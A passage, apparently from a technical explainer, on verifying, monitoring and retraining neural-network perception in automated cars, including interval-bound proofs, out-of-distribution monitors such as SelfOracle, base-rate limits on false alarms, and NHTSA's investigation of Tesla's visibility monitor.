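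Searching many groups also produces false alarms. If a detector misses 5 per cent of people whatever the conditions, and a team examines 720 groups of 20 people each, about 11 groups will show a miss rate of 20 per cent or more by chance. The team should confirm each weak group on new photos. Like a coverage measure, the search is limited to the properties on the list.

### Interval bounds on a function with a spike

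Testing checks individual inputs, and an error can always lie between them. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a region. The function $h$ is simple enough to do this by hand. Below $x = 4.25$, only the first of its three ReLU units can be active, so

$$h(x) = 3 - x + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4).$$

At $x = 4$ there is a post, and $h$ correctly outputs −1. The property to prove is that $h$ stays negative for every $x$ within a distance $r$ of 4, where $r$ is below 0.25. Interval bounds work out separately how large each part can get. The part $3 - x$ is at most $-1 + r$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ is at most $r$, so

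$$h(x) \le (-1 + r) + 8r = -1 + 9r.$$

| Radius $r$ | Upper bound | True maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | proved safe |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.16 | safe, but not proved |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40, at $x = 4.2$ | contains an error |

At a radius of 0.12, the bound is too loose because it combines the maximum of $3 - x$, at the left end of the interval, with the maximum of the ReLU unit, at the right end, and $x$ cannot be at both ends at once.

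A verifier can repair this by splitting the interval at 4, where the ReLU unit switches on. To the left of 4, the unit outputs zero and $h$ is at most −0.88. To the right, $3 - x$ is at most −1 and the unit adds at most 0.96, so $h$ is at most −0.04. $h$ is therefore negative on both halves, which completes the proof.

Another remedy is to bound the unit by a straight line instead of a single number. Between 3.88 and 4.12, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ never exceeds $0.5(x-4) + 0.06$. Substituting this line for the unit gives $h(x) \le -0.52 + 3(x-4)$, which is at most −0.16. This bound equals the true maximum because the line preserves the dependence of both parts on the same $x$. In deep networks, such bounds are rarely exact, and the leading verifiers combine them with splitting.

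The property is false at a radius of 0.20, so no method can prove it. A search that tries $x = 4.2$ disproves it with a single counterexample. If the object at 4.2 were a crouching person, however, the property itself would be the wrong requirement.

### Selecting the vehicle to follow

The first difficulty with a network in a car is finding a property that people can state in terms of the network's inputs. Cheng and colleagues give an example from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. A detector draws boxes around vehicles on the motorway, and other software finds the edges of the lane. A separate network takes up to ten boxes and the lane, then chooses which vehicle to follow or reports that there is none.

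If the camera detects only eight vehicles, slots 9 and 10 are empty, and the network should never choose either. This property is easy to write as inequalities because the inputs are a short list of coordinates rather than millions of pixels. The verifier looks for any set of boxes that leaves both slots empty but still leads the network to choose one. Cheng and colleagues present this as a demonstration of their tool and do not report the network's size or an outcome.

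A proof would rule out one absurd output, the choice of an empty slot, for every arrangement of boxes within the stated limits. It would not show that the network chooses the right vehicle among the eight, which is the harder part of the task. A few lines of ordinary code could also reject any choice of an empty slot while the car drives.

### A learned stand-in for the input specification

Safety properties are harder to specify formally for a network that works directly on camera images. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied a network from Audi that computes the next point the car should drive to, and its heading there, directly from the image. The goal was to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. But nobody can express "the road bends to the right"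 as a set of inequalities between pixel values.

They trained a second, small network, called a characteriser, to recognise this condition. People labelled images according to whether the road bends to the right, and the characteriser learned to reproduce the labels from the outputs of one of the main network's last layers. The verifier then searches for outputs of that layer that the characteriser classifies as a right-hand bend but that make the main network steer far left. If none exist, the property holds for every image that the characteriser recognises as a right-hand bend. The verifier needs to analyse only the last few layers, which also makes the calculation feasible.

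The result depends on which layer values the verifier covers. If these include everything that arbitrary pixels could produce, the verifier finds counterexamples that correspond to images without texture, which no camera on a road would record. Cheng and colleagues therefore allowed only values within the range seen in the training data. They often had to restrict the differences between neighbouring units as well. If two units each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, the allowed pairs fill only 19 per cent of the square that the separate ranges permit. The proof holds only while the layer's values stay within these limits, so a runtime monitor has to check that they do.

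With data from one stretch of a German motorway, they proved the property about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never outputs a straight-ahead course in a right-hand bend, and they suspected a weakness in the network itself. For some other conditions, such as vehicles in the neighbouring lane, the characteriser did little better than chance. They attributed this to the network's last layers, which tend to discard information that does not affect the output.

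The characteriser can also miss right-hand bends. If $\gamma$ is the probability that a frame shows such a bend and the characteriser misses it, the guarantee covers only a share $1 - \gamma$ of frames, provided that the main network is also safe on all the images used to train the characteriser. Suppose 10 per cent of frames show a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses 2 per cent of them. Then $\gamma$ is 0.002, and at ten frames a second the proof leaves out one frame every 50 seconds on average. Those frames may well be the dangerous ones, because both networks use the same features, and a bend that is hard for one to recognise may be hard for the other. Estimating $\gamma$ also requires data representative of the road, so the proof still depends on data coverage.

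### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual international competition runs verification tools on the same tasks and on hardware of equal cost. In the main part of the 2026 round, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with splitting, as in the example above. According to Ladner and colleagues, the networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The table shows the winner's results on five sets of image tasks.

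| Network | Property | Tasks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photo classifier with 138 million parameters | same class after changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | at least one box still reports the object | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | same class after small changes to all pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 |
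| Indoor classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters | same class after a tiny camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters | same class after changing pixels by up to one brightness step | 200 | 123 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends more on how many units can switch on or off within the region than on the number of parameters. For $h$ at a radius of 0.12, only one unit switches, so one split is enough. Li and Nguyen's tool Relusplitter makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting a network so that more units switch, without changing its function. The vision transformers have far fewer parameters than VGG16, but they contain operations more complicated than ReLU units.

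The detector result is the closest to driving perception, but an ordinary camera frame has about 770 times as many pixels as the detector's input images. The property also permits any number of false boxes, as long as one box still reports the object. The seemingly alarming traffic-sign result comes from at most nine photos, each tested with five sizes of change. Those classifiers also use weights restricted mostly to −1 and +1, which saves energy but is unusual in large detectors.

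A verifier can itself be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but the task designers had removed nearly all images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to detect. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

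### What a proof about small pixel changes leaves out

Most of these image properties concern small changes to a particular photo, so a proof for one photo of a pedestrian does not apply to the next, taken a tenth of a second later. The region a proof covers can be very small. One example given for the indoor tasks is a camera movement of 0.01 millimetres, while a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between two frames at ten frames a second, about 140,000 times as far.

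Ordinary changes on the road also exceed the usual pixel limits. Light haze that lets 90 per cent of the light through and mixes in 10 per cent of a grey of 0.7 raises a dark pixel from 0.3 to 0.34, or by ten of the 255 brightness steps. When a bright coat moves by one pixel in front of a dark wall, a pixel at its edge can change from 0.3 to 0.9, which is 153 steps. A limit large enough to allow such changes at every pixel would also allow the whole coat to take on the colour of the wall, so no detector could satisfy the property. When someone standing beside a parked car crouches, thousands of pixels change.

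Proofs of this kind also show only that an answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A detector that never reports a pedestrian would pass every test that checks whether its "no pedestrian" answer changes. The competition tasks mostly avoid this problem by starting from correctly labelled images, but a team that used its own wrong labels could prove that an error is stable.

The proof normally assumes exact arithmetic, while the car computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues report that counterexamples very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on numerical details of the computation. A proof with a small margin may therefore not hold on the car's chip, especially if engineers reduce the weights to 8 bits after the proof.

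Verifiers can handle more realistic changes if a generative model defines the set of inputs to check. In one set of competition tasks, a generator slants handwritten digits, and the verifier has to show that a classifier still recognises every version within a given range. The winner proved this for 64 of the 72 tasks and refuted it for the other 8. The same approach could in principle cover fog or a change of posture, but the proof would apply only to the fog or postures that the generator can produce.

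## Recognising unfamiliar inputs while the vehicle drives

The proof about Audi's steering network depends on a runtime monitor, a component that assesses during the drive whether the car should rely on the network's current output. Such a monitor computes a score from the image or from values inside the network, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score substitutes for comparing the output with a label, because nobody labels frames while the car is moving.

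Most published monitors score how unfamiliar a frame is. Unfamiliar frames and wrong outputs often occur together, but either can occur alone.

### Scores that a monitor can use

The network's own confidence is the easiest score to obtain. A monitor might accept a pedestrian box at 0.88 and trigger caution at 0.55. But confidence can rise on inputs far from the training data, as the functions $f$ and $g$ showed, and if the network misses a pedestrian, there is no box to check. A network that outputs a steering angle has no confidence score unless engineers add one.

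An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting weights. All $N$ networks process every frame, and the monitor measures how far their outputs spread around their mean $\mu(x)$:

$$\sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(F_n(x)-\mu(x)\right)^2}$$

If $f$ and $g$ form a two-member ensemble, their outputs at $x = 10$ are −7 and 8, and the spread of 7.5 clearly triggers an alarm. At $x = 4.25$ both output −1.25, so the spread is zero. If the object there is a person crouching beside a parked car, both networks miss the person and the monitor raises no alarm.

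Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. The software processes the frame several times, switching off a new random selection of units each time. The spread of the results is the score.

Schmidt and colleagues used feature distance to rank strange images, and it also works during driving if the car stores the features of enough training images.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a coarser variant that stores only which units were active. For each class, the monitor keeps the on-off patterns that correctly classified training images produced in a late layer. It raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from all of them by more than a few units. This monitor catches the whole of the false spike that $h$ has between two posts. The three ReLU units in $h$ are all off at 1, 2 and 4 and all on at 5, but between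 4 and 4.5 some are on and some are off, a pattern that never occurred in training. The spike is only 0.19 wide, however, so if posts were spread evenly between 4 and 4.5, 62 per cent of the alarms there would be for correct outputs. With $f$, which has no ReLU units, the monitor has nothing to record and misses the crouching person again.

Reconstruction error needs no access to the driving network. An autoencoder, the kind of network with which Bonnasse-Gahot compressed features, can also compress and rebuild whole images. If engineers train it only on sunny roads, it usually rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. The score is the mean squared difference between the $M$ values of the image $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$:

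$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(x_j-x'_j)^2$$

As with averaged features, a small object hardly changes this score. If the autoencoder completely fails to reconstruct a person who occupies 40 by 80 pixels, with a squared error of 0.1 per pixel, the score of a 1,920-by-1,080 frame rises by 0.00015.

### SelfOracle and the choice of a threshold

A score is useful only with a threshold, and nobody can tune the threshold on conditions that nobody has recorded. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, set it from normal driving alone. Their monitor, SelfOracle, works in four steps:

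1. An autoencoder learns to rebuild images from sunny drives.
2. The software computes the reconstruction error of every training image and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors.
3. The engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\epsilon$, and the threshold is the error that the fitted curve exceeds with probability $\epsilon$.
4. During the drive, the monitor averages the error over the last few frames, so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm, and compares the average with the threshold.

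In their example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15, which puts the threshold at about 1.5 times the average error for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and about 1.7 times for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

The tests of SelfOracle used a simulator and three networks that steer a car from camera images. Each network drove three tracks under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition was sunny, like the training data, and the other seven had night, rain, snow, fog or a combination. An alarm counted as a success only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of these failures, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions.

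The detailed results for one of the networks, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, are less favourable. With the best-known type of autoencoder and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the monitor predicted 149 of 196 failures. Its false-alarm rate was 4.2 per cent in sunny conditions, close to the target, but 13.4 per cent in the unfamiliar conditions, where 304 of the 453 alarms were false. The stricter threshold for $\epsilon = 0.01$ cut the false-alarm rate in sunny conditions to 0.3 per cent but lowered the share of failures predicted from 76 to 55 per cent.

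Stocco and Calzana compared SelfOracle with a feature-distance monitor they built from the published description of DeepRoad. SelfOracle did much better, but the test provides little evidence about feature distance in general, because the comparison monitor reduced its features to three dimensions and used a network trained on general photos rather than the driving network.

### Ensembles against reconstruction error

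A later experiment in the same simulator used ensembles to try to predict 265 failures one to three seconds ahead (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*). The failures happened in extreme weather, in moderate weather, or on a sunny, familiar road where deliberately impaired versions of DAVE-2 drove badly. The table gives recall (the share of failures that the monitor predicted) and precision (the share of its alarms that were right), both averaged over the three lead times.

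| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Impaired network, sunny road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |

ThirdEye scores maps that show which image regions most influence the network. SelfOracle did worst on the sunny road, where the images look like its training data and only the driving is wrong. It predicted 41 per cent of those failures three seconds before they happened.

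More than half the small ensemble's alarms in the extreme-weather test were false, which does not fit the abstract's claim that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. The precision figures also may not hold on the road, where failures are much rarer than normal driving. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms on only three sunny simulations, one for each type of failure, but their tests included hundreds of failures.

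The recordings came from an earlier study, but Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles. The scores therefore seem to measure how much the new networks disagreed about frames on which other networks had failed. On the sunny road, the new networks may have disagreed because when a car drifts towards the verge, its camera records the road from an unusual angle.

Five copies of DAVE-2 needed 2.5 milliseconds per image, against 12.8 for SelfOracle, and ThirdEye was by far the slowest. But DAVE-2 is tiny and processes crops of 80 by 160 pixels. Running five copies may not be feasible for a large detector that already uses most of the car's computing power.

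### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

SelfOracle's two kinds of mistake fit into a table. The rows describe the input, the columns describe the driving network's output, and each cell shows what a perfect monitor for unfamiliar inputs would do.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Adult crossing in clear daylight, detected: no alarm | Adult in clear daylight, missed because of the background: no alarm, although one is needed |
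| **Unfamiliar input** | Adult in the first snow of the year, detected: needless alarm | Adult in thick smoke, missed: useful alarm |

A monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs perfectly can still be a poor safety device. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 frames are unfamiliar, and the detector being monitored is wrong on 20 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would make 200 errors on unfamiliar frames and 990 on familiar ones. The monitor would catch only the first 200, or 17 per cent of all errors, and 800 of its 1,000 alarms would concern correct outputs.

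Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it rejects, whether or not the inputs are unfamiliar. In their experiments on common image datasets, very good scores for recognising unfamiliar images gave a false impression of safety, and the monitor that scored best on that task was not always the best at catching errors. They also found that monitors improve if engineers remove training images that the network gets wrong before fitting the monitor. Otherwise the monitor stores those images as examples of normal, trustworthy operation.

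Their argument is convincing for evaluation, because a planner depends on a correct list of pedestrians and cannot directly use the fact that a frame is unusual. It is less decisive for building a monitor, because a monitor of errors requires examples of errors, and the team has none from conditions it never recorded. A correct output on an unfamiliar input can also be luck. For example, the function $g$ correctly rejects a post at $x = 5.5$, just before the region where it goes wrong. An alarm there is useful, even though it is formally unnecessary because the output is correct. A team can reasonably use unfamiliarity as one of several scores and measure the result by the number of missed pedestrians.

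### SMIRK's second check before braking

Few manufacturers publish how a monitor fits into the safety argument for a car. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, was designed to be an exception. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component, along with the code. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The researchers followed AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that learned components are safe, and chose a minimal operational design domain.

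When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a version of the YOLO detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then checks whether the detected figure resembles those in the training data. The system brakes only if YOLO detects a pedestrian and the autoencoder accepts the input.

The monitor therefore prevents needless braking, for example for a kind of object that the detector never learned to reject. But it can also reject a correct detection. If the detector finds a person with a probability of 95 per cent and the autoencoder accepts 95 per cent of real people, independently of the detector, the system brakes for about 90 per cent of people. Someone in an unusual costume is more likely to be among the 10 per cent it misses. This can be defensible when a driver is in charge and the system only assists. A driverless taxi has nobody else to brake, so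 if the same autoencoder with the same threshold rejects a figure ahead, the car should become more cautious instead of ignoring the detection.

### What no monitor can learn from familiar data alone

Developers usually fit a monitor to familiar data and hope that it will recognise unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined when this hope is mathematically justified. They call the task learnable if some training procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the performance of the best monitor in its class for every distribution of unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

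If there is no restriction on how familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no procedure can reliably learn the best monitor from the training data, except in trivial cases. For example, posts occasionally produce the outline at $x = 4.25$. In one city, a new type of delivery robot produces the same outline a hundred times as often, so the best monitor raises an alarm there. Another city has no such robots, and the best monitor stays silent. The training data contain only posts and pedestrians and are identical in both cities, so a procedure that learns from them produces the same monitor for both and is wrong in one.

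Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they do not overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues prove this, under certain technical conditions, for classes of functions that have limited capacity and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. They also prove that, without overlap, the task is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the class of functions is rich enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but for 1,920-by-1,080 colour frames it has about 15 million digits, so this result offers no practical assurance.

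The impossibility results apply to a monitor that must handle every kind of unfamiliar input. They do not rule out a good monitor for fog, glare or smoke, provided that developers list and test these conditions. However, the list can be incomplete, which is also a problem with coverage measures.

### One unfamiliar frame in 10,000

Even a monitor that does well in tests can raise mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar frames are rare. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the monitor detects 95 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest. The share of its alarms that are right is

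$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0019,$$

or about 0.2 per cent. At ten frames a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 frames. Between three and four of them are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches nearly all of these, but it also raises about 1,800 false alarms. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 frames.

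This problem is often hard to see in published test scores. Schmidt and colleagues reported that their best method ranked a real bad-weather image above a normal one 99.9 per cent of the time. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that detects 95 per cent of the bad-weather images would also flag 0.3 per cent of normal ones. The method would then raise about 116 false alarms an hour and only three or four correct ones.

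Benchmarks for unusual objects on the road are stricter about location. SegmentMeIfYouCan (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) requires a method to mark the exact pixels of an unknown object, such as an animal on the carriageway. A common measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the method marks wrongly when its threshold is set to detect 95 per cent of the unusual ones. Even a rate of 1 per cent is about 20,000 pixels in a 1,920-by-1,080 frame, enough for six phantom objects of 40 by 80 pixels if the errors cluster. Simple software can remove most scattered errors, so the percentage alone does not determine how often the car would brake.

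### Filtering over time and graded responses

Requiring several alarms in a row removes many false ones. If false alarms occur independently in each frame with a probability of 5 per cent, a run of five begins about once every 90 hours. A cloud of smoke that stays in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames, and a monitor with a 95 per cent detection rate will almost certainly flag five in a row. Waiting for five alarms delays the response by half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

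Like missed detections, false alarms are rarely independent in practice. If a wet street or low sun makes each false alarm last two seconds, the 1,800 false frames an hour form 90 episodes, and a rule requiring five flagged frames in a row removes none of them. Unfamiliar frames also cluster. At the assumed rate, a three-second scene of smoke would occur about once every eight hours, so there would be roughly 750 false episodes for each real one. A team should therefore count episodes in long recordings of ordinary driving instead of estimating their number from a per-frame rate.

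The car can also respond in steps, so that a weak suspicion triggers only a mild response. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds that the scene is unfamiliar by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The probabilities below assume a starting probability of one in 10,000 and a scene that stays the same across the frames. The responses listed are examples.

| Alarms in a row | Probability that the scene is unfamiliar | Possible response |
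|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | report pedestrians at a lower confidence |
| 2 | 3.5% | stop accelerating |
| 3 | 41% | slow from 50 to 40 km/h |
| 4 | 93% | warn the driver, or look for a safe place to stop |

Slowing to 40 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 23 to 16 metres, on the braking figures used earlier, and inconveniences the passengers little if the alarm was false. When one lasting cause triggers all the alarms, four in a row may be hardly stronger evidence than one, and the probability can stay near 0.2 per cent. Combining scores with different weaknesses, such as ensemble spread and a direct measurement of visibility, helps more than repeating the same score.

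Drivers learn to ignore a warning that is nearly always wrong, so designers are under pressure to raise its threshold or make it less intrusive. Either change makes a late or unnoticed warning more likely when visibility really is poor.

### The US investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system for its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. The system is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. US regulators have been examining it since 2024.

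NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of vehicles concerned at 2,410,002. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document for that analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent, possibly related incidents.

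The defect is still an allegation. NHTSA defines it as a failure of the system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately" in reduced visibility. So far, the agency has concluded that the available data "raise concerns" about such a failure in both the original system and the updated one. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*), but this step is not a finding that the vehicles are defective.

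NHTSA is more definite about the crashes it had reviewed, in which the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A last-moment warning is practically useless, because a driver at 100 km/h who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before braking.

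Tesla began developing an update of the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023 to the agency. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, since "affected" need not mean "prevented", and Tesla's analysis indicated no such effect for the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

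Nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails. Drives in which a warning came in time and nothing happened do not appear in crash reports, and neither do most false alarms. The agency asked for much of the missing information on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 12 August to supply, among other things:

- the miles driven with FSD each month since July 2024;
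- the thresholds that trigger each alert, and the counts of true and false alarms and of correct and missed detections for two versions of the monitor;
- the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the training, validation and test data;
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise;
- the reasons for a change in 2024 that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

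The agency also wants to know which updates reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more missed detections. The agency could use the answers to check whether Tesla reduced false alarms by accepting later warnings, but the request alone does not show that Tesla did so.

The letter has to define what the monitor should recognise, which is itself a specification problem. Its definition covers conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that keep the software from classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote adds that wipers may clear ordinary rain and that headlights may overcome darkness. Whether a shower meets this definition could therefore depend on how worn the car's wipers are.

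The investigation was still open in autumn 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The article covers a crash on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. The investigators had not confirmed that the software was active or established that poor visibility played any part.

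## Reducing the gaps through data, training and system design

A runtime monitor can slow the car in thick smoke, but the detector still hasn't been trained on examples of people in smoke. Closing that gap requires new data, a different training method, or a change to the rest of the vehicle. Each remedy has a drawback, often new errors on inputs that the old network handled correctly.

### Finding and labelling the missing cases

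A fleet records far more than people can label. Suppose it has stored 10 million scenes, of which 2,000 show someone crouching beside a parked car. A random sample of 10,000 scenes contains two of them on average. If engineers instead use software to pick the 10,000 scenes whose features are most similar to those of a few known examples, the selection might contain 1,000. Software can also search for signs of an error, such as hard braking or an object that the lidar registers but the camera detector misses. If the detector finds a person only in frame 30, a tracker can follow the person back through the earlier frames and mark those frames as misses.

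In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) ranked recorded objects by how little training data lay near them in feature space, then added the rarest to the training set. Detection of rare objects improved by 31 per cent. They recommend searching for rare objects rather than difficult ones, because an object that is far away or mostly hidden stays ambiguous however many similar examples a team labels. But this ranking overlooks a scooter rider whose features resemble a pedestrian's.

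Mining also changes the mix of examples in the training data. Suppose one in ten outlines of a certain shape is a crouching person and the rest are posts. If the team adds mined examples until there are 15 times as many crouching people, people make up 15 of every 24 such outlines, or 63 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports every outline of this shape as a person, although nine in ten on the road are posts. Engineers can give the mined examples less weight, but that reduces the benefit of mining.

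Relabelling corrects what a network learns from existing images, and software such as Kang and colleagues' label-checking system helps reviewers find wrong labels faster. Changing a labelling rule takes more work because it affects every old image. If a team gives scooter riders their own class and needs ten minutes to check each scene, checking 10,000 scenes takes about 1,700 hours. The team must also relabel the test set, or correct predictions of the new class will count as errors.

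Synthetic images help where the fleet has recorded almost nothing, and the software that draws them also supplies the labels. In *Playing for Data* (2016), Richter, Vineet and colleagues took street scenes from a computer game. A network trained on these scenes and a third of the real photos in CamVid, a small set of labelled street scenes, classified pixels more accurately than one trained on all the real photos alone. Image generators are now far more realistic, but Gannamaneni and colleagues still cautioned in 2025 that generated images differ from what the network normally receives.

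A network can use the difference between synthetic and real images as a shortcut. If every crouching person in the training set is synthetic, the network may learn to recognise the renderer's clean edges instead of the posture. It would then do well on other synthetic images but fail on real roads. A team should therefore reserve some real examples for testing, even if it has only a few dozen.

### Changing how the network trains

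Augmentation makes altered copies of labelled images and keeps the labels. The haze formula $tx + (1-t)g$ can turn each clear photo into a series of hazy ones. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested detectors on photos with artificial noise, blur and weather. A detector trained on Cityscapes kept about a third of its normal score on these photos. Adding copies of the training photos, repainted in the style of artworks, to the training set raised this to nearly half and hardly changed the detector's score on clear photos.

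The gain depends on whether the alterations resemble real road conditions, and overly strong ones do harm. With $t = 0.005$, the contrast at an edge between brightness 0.3 and 0.9 shrinks from 0.6 to 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. A pedestrian who is still labeled is then no longer visible in the image, so the network can lower its loss only by predicting the pedestrian from whatever else remains in the frame.

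Adversarial training uses the worst small change to each image instead of a random one:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(f_w(x_i + \delta),\, y_i)$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel value, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), training this way raised a network's accuracy from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 photos attacked with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Its accuracy on untouched photos fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent.

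Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images because it teaches the network to ignore useful features that an attacker can change. Suppose a detector can identify objects by their outline, which gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, or by thousands of faint texture values, which together give it 98 per cent of the time. An attacker can shift all the texture values invisibly but cannot change the outline. After adversarial training, the detector ignores the texture, so its accuracy without an attacker drops from 98 to 90 per cent.

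Larger networks and more data have narrowed the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74 per cent accuracy under attack on the same dataset and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent with further scaling. These figures measure robustness to tiny changes in small photos and do not show that a network can withstand a large printed patch or recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar posture.

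Loss weights make training focus on particular errors. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) multiplied the loss on each example by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the network's confidence in the correct answer. Without this factor, the loss on a pedestrian at confidence 0.05 is about 23 times the loss on one at 0.88. With it, the ratio is about 1,500. Their detector's average precision on COCO, a large photo collection, rose from 31.1 to 34.0 per cent. But the formula emphasises difficult examples whether or not they are dangerous, and it treats a mislabelled example as a very difficult one.

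Weighting errors by danger requires a judgement about severity and produces more false detections. With the tenfold weight on pedestrians described earlier, the detector reports every outline that has more than a 9 per cent chance of being a person. Among outlines with a 15 per cent chance, it reports 17 false pedestrians for every three real ones.

A team can also start from a large pretrained model and adapt it to driving. Shifman and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift changed the answers of DINOv2 less than half as often as those of ResNet-50. Adapting the model can destroy part of this advantage. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that retraining all of a model's weights gave 2 per cent higher accuracy on familiar images than retraining only the last layer, but 7 per cent lower accuracy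 on shifted ones, averaged over ten datasets. A team that tests only on familiar images would therefore choose the worse method for the road. Large models also need more computing power in the car, and their developers seldom publish exactly which images they used for training.

### New errors after retraining

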